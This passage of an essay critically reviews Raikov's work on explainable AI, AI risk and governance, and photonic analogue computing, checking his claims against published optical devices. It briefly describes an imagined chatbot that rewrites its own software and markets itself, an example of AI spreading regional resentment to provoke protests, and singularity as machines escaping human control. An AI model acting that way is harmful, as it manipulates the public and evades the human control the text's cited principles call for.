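Raikov has also applied cognitive semantics to the problem of explaining AI's conclusions. In his 2022 article, he recalls that the expert systems of some forty years earlier had only 300 to 400 rules and still couldn't explain their conclusions clearly. Engineers coped by adding more elaborate logic and extra knowledge bases. He doubts that this will work for networks with hundreds of layers and trillions of parameters, because each black box that researchers open has others inside. He also distinguishes explanations that people can check step by step from those that only the user can judge. A user who understands the question differently may reject a logically sound explanation.

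The 2024 paper develops this for large language models. Three of Raikov's co-authors work at the Marche Polytechnic University in Ancona, Italy: Alberto Giretti in its construction and civil engineering department, and Massimiliano Pirani and Luca Spalazzi in information engineering. Pirani had written two papers with Raikov in 2022. Another co-author, Meng Guo, is from Jinan. Raikov and his co-authors propose using the convergent method to steer people and a language model towards an explanation, and add two tools.

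A causal loop diagram shows how causes feed back on each other. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change, as when new users attract more users. In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it, as when growth leads to overcrowding, which drives users away.

The other is the eigenform, a stable object that arises from an observer's repeated interaction with its surroundings. Raikov and colleagues write it as

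Kb = λb

where b is a state, K is the act of observing or handling it, and λ is a number. Suppose K turns any pair (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). Then (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which has the same proportions at three times the size, so λ is 3. The pair (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), which is not a multiple of it, so (1, 0) doesn't qualify.

The authors mistakenly take the existence of λ as a sign that the system is stable. If the act in the example is repeated, (3, 3) becomes (9, 9) and then (27, 27). The proportions stay fixed, but the size keeps growing. The size stays within bounds only if λ lies between −1 and 1.

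They illustrate both tools with an imaginary chatbot that has to keep its buyers satisfied. It can write new features for itself and advertise them. Two eigenforms stand for influences that the chatbot detects but cannot identify. One hinders feature development, and the other appears when users request more features and lowers satisfaction. In a 100-day simulation, the number of buyers rises when the chatbot intervenes fully.

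No real language model drew the diagrams or worked out the equations. The paper calls this a thought experiment, and the simulation can only show what follows from the assumed equations. An eigenform here is a label for an unknown cause, much like an unobserved variable in statistics. The label is useful because it marks where people need to help the model, but it doesn't explain the cause.

The paper's only accuracy figure is 33%, for software that built cognitive maps automatically in an earlier study by Raikov and others. That is far below the 93% he reported in 2020 for identifying a map's factors, probably because checking a map that people have drawn is easier than creating one. The authors attribute the low figure to small datasets and expect language models to raise it sharply, but they give no new figure. They asked several language models about photonic materials and received answers,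 but this didn't test how accurately the models build maps. They also didn't compare explanations made with and without their method or time how quickly people understood them, so they have no evidence for the "accelerating" in their title. They complained that language models could consider only about 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, but Google had announced a model three months earlier that could take a million.

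### Risks and governance

Raikov gave his fullest answers on AI risk in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Pashentsev, 2021), a survey of 19 experts from ten countries about threats to "psychological security", roughly a population's protection from manipulation. Evgeny Pashentsev works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and coordinates a research group on the subject, to which Raikov belongs. Pashentsev's profile lists Raikov as a chief researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy and a leading researcher at the Institute of Control Sciences, so the higher grade of chief researcher in Math-Net.Ru's entry probably refers to the philosophy post.

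Raikov worried most about hidden information attacks. In his example, one region has a fine medical centre whose charismatic head has trained generations of local doctors, and the neighbouring region has nothing like it. An AI system could find this inequality in large datasets and spread resentment about it in the region without the centre until people protest.

Raikov called for a special international agreement that would adapt countries' differing ethical codes. He thought ordinary meetings would not produce it because they generate ideas without bringing them together, so he recommended a platform that makes discussion converge. Matthew Crosston, an American respondent, considered international cooperation almost irrelevant because malicious AI operates far below the level that treaties and sanctions can reach. Raikov also called AI systems the only technological defence against malicious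 AI. That goes too far, since a digital signature can help show that a video is genuine without AI.

Raikov declined to answer a question about threats to Russia, saying that public discussion would give the country's enemies ideas. Among the other Russians in the survey, Pavel Karasev named foreign influence operations and Sergey Sebekin named deepfakes. Raikov partly blamed the West, led by the United States, for the growth of conflict in Northeast Asia. He thought China, Japan and South Korea were under the greatest threat, describing them as America's most dangerous economic competitors.

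He also warned that strong AI might help to create psychological weapons, and he returned to the idea in a chapter he wrote alone for *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*. In *Unpredictable Threats from the Malicious Use of Artificial Strong Intelligence*, Raikov (2023) argues that opponents can to some extent predict attacks planned with today's AI, because it runs on logic and neural networks. He says they cannot predict uncaused decisions made by free will, which he expects strong AI to make possible. But an attacker can be unpredictable without free will by choosing at random between several good plans, as game theorists have recommended for decades.

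His 2022 article deals with more ordinary problems. It mentions growing cyber threats and unethical uses of AI, and raises the questions of whether too much transparency could overload users and whether attractive graphics could make them trust a system too much. It also discusses the role of explanations in deciding who is legally liable.

The Khanty-Mansiysk slides, which already list the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan among Raikov's affiliations, include unattributed principles for AI. Under these principles, AI must be 100% safe for people and must not threaten their jobs, someone must be personally responsible for any damage, and people must always keep the right to make responsible choices. No technology is 100% safe, and the rule on jobs is in tension with another slide, which suggests that AI can replace doctors' diagnostic experience. The principles also call for building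 strong AI, even though the slides give its drawback as the "danger of singularity", where singularity means the point at which self-improving machines escape human control.

The most specific principle requires especially strict human control over AI that can act autonomously and develop itself. It would cover the chatbot Raikov and his co-authors imagined two years later, which rewrites its own software and advertises the results by itself.

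## Photonic AI and the work in Jinan

Raikov thinks digital software leaves out feelings and intuitions, and his main technical proposal for reaching them is a computer that works with light. He set out the idea in the ten short chapters of *Photonic Artificial Intelligence* (Raikov, 2024). According to the Institute of the Information Society (IIS, 2024), such a system could cut AI training time almost to zero and help AI take account of feelings, "the chaos of thoughts" and transcendental states of mind. He also lectured on it in May 2025, in a talk subtitled "Analog Past, Digital Present, and Photonic Future" (Tsinghua University's *AI*, 2025).

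He has developed the design with Meng Guo in Jinan. In 2025 they published a chapter on it and, with two co-inventors, received a US patent for an image-recognition device of this kind. Inventors don't have to build a device to get a US patent for it. *Architecture of full-analogue photonic AI for non-standard problem solving* (Raikov, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the design. *Frontiers in Physics* published it in January as a "hypothesis and theory" article.

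### The three subsystems

On his March 2026 slides, Raikov divides the machine into three parts:

1. The image store is a translucent plate split into cells, with one training picture in each. Each plate covers one class of object, such as stars.
2. The training unit sends a laser beam through all the cells at once. Optics take the Fourier transform of the pictures and combine them, and the beams meet at one point in a holographic memory. Each class gets its own point.
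3. The recogniser sends light from a camera or telescope to every point in the memory. Matching points light up, and a grid of detectors shows which is brightest.

A Fourier transform breaks a picture into striped patterns of different widths. A lens does this without any calculation, because light from broad stripes lands near the centre of its focal plane and light from fine stripes lands further out. Raikov correctly points out that a digital computer needs millions of operations to do what the lens does in one step. The standard digital method takes roughly 20 million for a picture of a million pixels.

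Recognising patterns this way goes back to 1964. Roman Skidanov, who leads an optical computing team in Samara, says in Samara University's *The Superpower of the Photonic Computer* (2026) that such devices stayed in use until the early 21st century, as faster digital computers gradually replaced them. Raikov makes the bolder proposal that one holographic plate can replace a many-layered neural network and its training.

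Whether the machine can tell two classes of pictures apart depends on how the plate combines the pictures. Suppose the plate adds them up, and each picture has two pixels. One class contains the pictures with both pixels lit or both dark, and the other contains those with exactly one lit. Each class adds up to one unit of light at each pixel, so the machine can't tell them apart, but a neural network with a nonlinear step between its layers can.

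Raikov also writes that the memory can return individual pictures recorded at one point. If it keeps them separate, recognition means finding the stored picture closest to the new one. That solves the two-pixel problem, and light could compare the new picture with all the stored ones at once. But a digital computer can also match pictures without training, so the instant training would not depend on the optics. Storage would also be a constraint. Raikov estimates that a plate can hold at most about 100 analogue pictures of faces per square millimetre, so a billion pictures would need ten square metres. For digital holograms, he gives a higher practical figure of about 166 per square millimetre.

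### The sampling argument

Raikov's main objection to digital AI is that it must first convert a continuous signal into separate numbers. He learned the theory of this conversion from one of its founders, Vladimir Kotelnikov, whom he thanks as his teacher in the 2026 article. Under Kotelnikov's 1933 sampling theorem, samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency determine the signal completely.

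When a computer samples a 9 kHz tone 10,000 times a second, the tone completes nine-tenths of a cycle between samples. Moving back one-tenth of a cycle would give the same values, so the samples match those of a 1 kHz tone. Engineers call this error aliasing. Sampling more than 18,000 times a second avoids it, and the computer can then in principle recover the tone exactly.

To avoid aliasing, engineers filter out frequencies above half the sampling rate, and Raikov is right that this information is lost. The usual remedy is to sample faster. Optical devices also have limits. The finite width of a telescope's mirror, for example, removes detail below a certain size, so a camera with small enough pixels can in principle capture all the detail that gets through.

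Raikov lists four other sources of error: rounding each sample to a fixed number of bits, taking a finite time to measure it, unsteady timing, and imperfect reconstruction. Engineers can reduce all four. Each extra bit, for example, halves the rounding error. He also concedes that flaws in telescopes distort signals more than sampling does.

His argument is weakest for light of very high frequency. He notes that gamma rays from cosmic events can reach 10³⁰ Hz, which is far too fast to sample. But astronomers can instead measure a photon's energy and calculate its frequency from E = hν, a formula he quotes. China's LHAASO observatory has used this method, with digital electronics, to detect gamma rays of more than 3 × 10²⁹ Hz.

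A better argument for analogue computing is that it saves energy. Stroev and Berloff (2023) write in *Renaissance of Analogue Optical Computing* that converting light into electronic signals uses a significant share of a hybrid machine's energy and slows it down. A machine that converts only its final answer would avoid most of that energy use and delay. But they think optics is unlikely to replace electronics as the universal platform in the foreseeable future, and expect it to be used in specialised hardware.

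### Noise and precision

Analogue signals lose information too. If a beam's brightness fluctuates by 1%, a detector can distinguish only about 100 levels, fewer than the 256 of an 8-bit converter. Errors can also build up from one analogue step to the next, whereas a digital circuit restores each bit to 0 or 1.

Raikov replies that optics can remove noise without digital processing. Mixing the signal with a laser beam brings out the part with a steady rhythm. Pinholes block stray light, and colour filters can pass a band only 0.5 nanometres wide. Fast shutters can pick out a pulse from constant background light, and adaptive optics can correct a telescope's larger distortions.

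These are established techniques, but they mostly deal with noise that arrives with the signal and do much less about errors that the holograms and detectors add afterwards. The colour filters also throw away most of the spectrum, which conflicts with his requirement that the AI process "an infinite signal spectrum".

He acknowledges that analogue optics can't yet reach the sensitivity or noise rejection he needs, because the materials and a proven method are missing, but he expects it to extend the range of detectable frequencies by a factor of ten million to a billion. He doesn't give a starting frequency. From a 1 MHz electronic converter, the range would reach roughly infrared and visible light, which is plausible, but from the best spectrometers he cites, it would reach gamma rays, which ordinary lenses can't focus.

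### The argument from the early universe

The 2026 article also reaches the case for analogue AI by a stranger route. As a thought experiment, Raikov asks what kind of AI could help physicists find cosmic strings or show that a photon has an internal structure. He then applies the stability condition from his meetings to the first moments of the universe, when bodies such as photons might have formed. For a new body he arrives at

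−Sₓ × (Sᵢ′ − Sₓ′) < 0

Sᵢ is the entropy inside the body, Sₓ is the entropy it exchanges with its surroundings, and a dash marks a rate of change. Raikov writes that this shows the AI "should be completely full-analogue". The formula has no term for how a computer represents data, so it gives no reason to prefer analogue to digital.

The short formula also leaves out a part of the longer formula it comes from, namely (Sₚ − Sᵢ)(1 + N) multiplied by its own rate of change, where Sₚ is a very large constant and N is the number of compartments in the body. Under his assumptions this part is positive and can easily outweigh the rest. For example, let Sₚ = 100, Sᵢ = 0.1, Sₓ = 1, N = 9, Sᵢ′ = −1 and Sₓ′ = −2. The body then counts as stable under the short formula, which gives −1, but not under the full one, which gives about 9,989.

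Raikov also suggests an experiment in which a telescope would collect single photons from two stars, keep only those with matching energy, polarisation and other properties, and send them through a double slit. If the two stars produced different patterns, the photons might have a hidden structure. He says the filtering is the hard part. But the pattern also depends on how wide each star appears from Earth, an effect that astronomers have used since 1920 to measure stars' diameters.

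### What exists and what is planned

On his slides, Raikov puts the project at technology readiness level 2 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 9. Level 2 means that a concept has been worked out, and level 3 means that experiments have begun to test its key parts. His January article describes the project as conceptual and reports no test of the whole design, which fits level 2 better. Some of the parts, such as lasers, lenses and detectors, are already on sale, but the rewritable holographic memory needs new materials. He suggests lithium niobate with added iron as one candidate.

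He plans two years for a commercial prototype that recognises patterns and another two and a half for a fully analogue version. If the stages began in March 2026 and ran one after the other, the second would end around September 2030. In his slides, he invites international partners and asks for funding.

He expects supercomputing performance to increase by five to six orders of magnitude, or 100,000 to a million times. This is very hard to achieve with a device that handles only part of the work. If an optical unit did 99% of a supercomputer's work instantly, the other 1% would limit the overall gain to 100 times. For a gain of 100,000 times, ordinary processors could do at most one part in 100,000 of the work.

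Raikov doesn't show on the slides how he derived the figure, but they include a comparison that could be its source. ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University, performs 74,800 trillion operations per second per watt, against 0.52 trillion for an Nvidia graphics processor, a ratio of about 144,000. But the ratio of their speeds is only about 29, and ACCEL achieved its figures while sorting photographs into three classes. *An all-optical convolutional neural network for image identification* (2025) also mentions a possible further gain of five to six orders of magnitude if much faster detectors replace the present ones.

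ACCEL is the closest of these machines to Raikov's ideal. Light passes through etched glass plates onto 1,024 sensors, and analogue electronics combine the sensors' currents without converting them to digital form. ACCEL takes 72 nanoseconds per picture and was right 82% of the time on the three-class test. With handwritten digits it scored 90.9% on its own and 97.1% with a small digital network added. Raikov objects that it still has layers and needs training in many steps.

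Microsoft's machine shows how much effort analogue precision takes. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes its 16 tiny lamps and 16 detectors, enough for 256 weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The team reached 4,096 weights at 9-bit precision by running 16 small networks in turn. The signal circulates until it settles, which counteracts some of the noise. It can settle in 180 nanoseconds, but the team measured for 6,400 nanoseconds to average out the remaining fluctuations.

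Kalinin and colleagues trained the networks on a digital model of the machine. Raikov says they claimed that training takes only 10% of the energy. But they wrote that running trained models accounts for 90% of the energy used in commercial AI, which is a figure for the industry and not for their machine.

The device at Samara University in Russia is closest to Raikov's in layout, with a single patterned element between two lenses that perform Fourier transforms. Skidanov, Doskolovich and colleagues (2026), in *An Analog Photonic Computing Device Based on a Diffractive Neural Network*, found that the optics of their first version recognised at most 85% of handwritten digits. They blamed stray reflections, misaligned detection zones and other flaws. A small digital network that corrected the output raised accuracy to 96.9%, and an improved version reached 98.7%. Purely digital networks had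 passed 99.7% by 2013.

The improved device draws 56 watts. It uses 0.94 joules to process a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, while an Nvidia RTX 4090 processor running a standard recognition program uses 12.7 joules and takes about twice as long. On pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the Nvidia processor is slightly faster. In his interview, Skidanov says that light crosses the device in about one nanosecond, but loading a picture and reading the answer take about 17 milliseconds. Samara University also reports his estimate that modulators made of tiny mirrors could cut this to 0.1 milliseconds. Raikov's phrase "one operation" does not account for such delays.

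Raikov has also contributed to a working chip, which he, Ye Zhang, Meng Guo and five others described in a 2026 paper in the journal *Neural Networks*. Zhang (2026) explains in *State-of-the-Art Optical Chip for Digital Earth* that a foundry in Singapore made the chips, which multiply numbers by making two light beams interfere. One beam carries the input and the other carries the weight. If their strengths are 3 and 2, one detector receives half of (3 + 2)², or 12.5, and the other receives half of (3 − 2)², or 0.5. The difference is 12, which is twice 3 × 2.

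The real output isn't exactly proportional to the product, so the team corrects for the error. In tests on three very small networks, with 7 to 11 neurons in their hidden layers, the chip scored 96% to 97.3%, compared with 100% for an ideal calculation. Zhang also reports that networks for recognising digits and clothes can use an average of about four to six bits per number and lose less than 1% in accuracy. A genetic algorithm, the tool Raikov used to search for plans, set the number of bits.

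This result is real, but it doesn't test full-analogue AI, because the chip runs ordinary layered networks, which Raikov wants to replace with a holographic plate. The companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which both appear on his slides, also combine optics with electronics and reach nearly digital precision, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*.

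### Planning for the Belt and Road, the SCO and BRICS

In his March 2026 slides, Raikov proposes using the technology to speed up strategic planning for three international groupings: the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad; the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic bloc; and BRICS, a group of emerging economies. The subjects he lists include climate change, energy, migration, health, regional conflicts and disasters. He says such planning involves many states with different and vaguely stated goals, thousands of factors and unreliable information, and that emergencies may leave little time. He concludes that this planning needs AI and high-performance computing.

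Faster computers would help with some of this. One of his examples, a joint plan to cut emissions on land and at sea, requires detailed simulations of both. For meetings, he presents the convergent method alongside the photonic machine. Delegates facing thousands of factors would first have to shorten the list, as the tourism planners did in their four-hour session. If computation took one minute of such a meeting, a machine a million times faster could save at most that minute.

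Getting people to agree takes most of the time, and governments may have good reasons not to agree. India belongs to both BRICS and the SCO but has long refused to endorse the Belt and Road, partly because one of its main routes runs through territory in Kashmir that India claims. Indian and Chinese officials already understand each other's positions, and faster simulations or better image recognition would not settle who owns the land.
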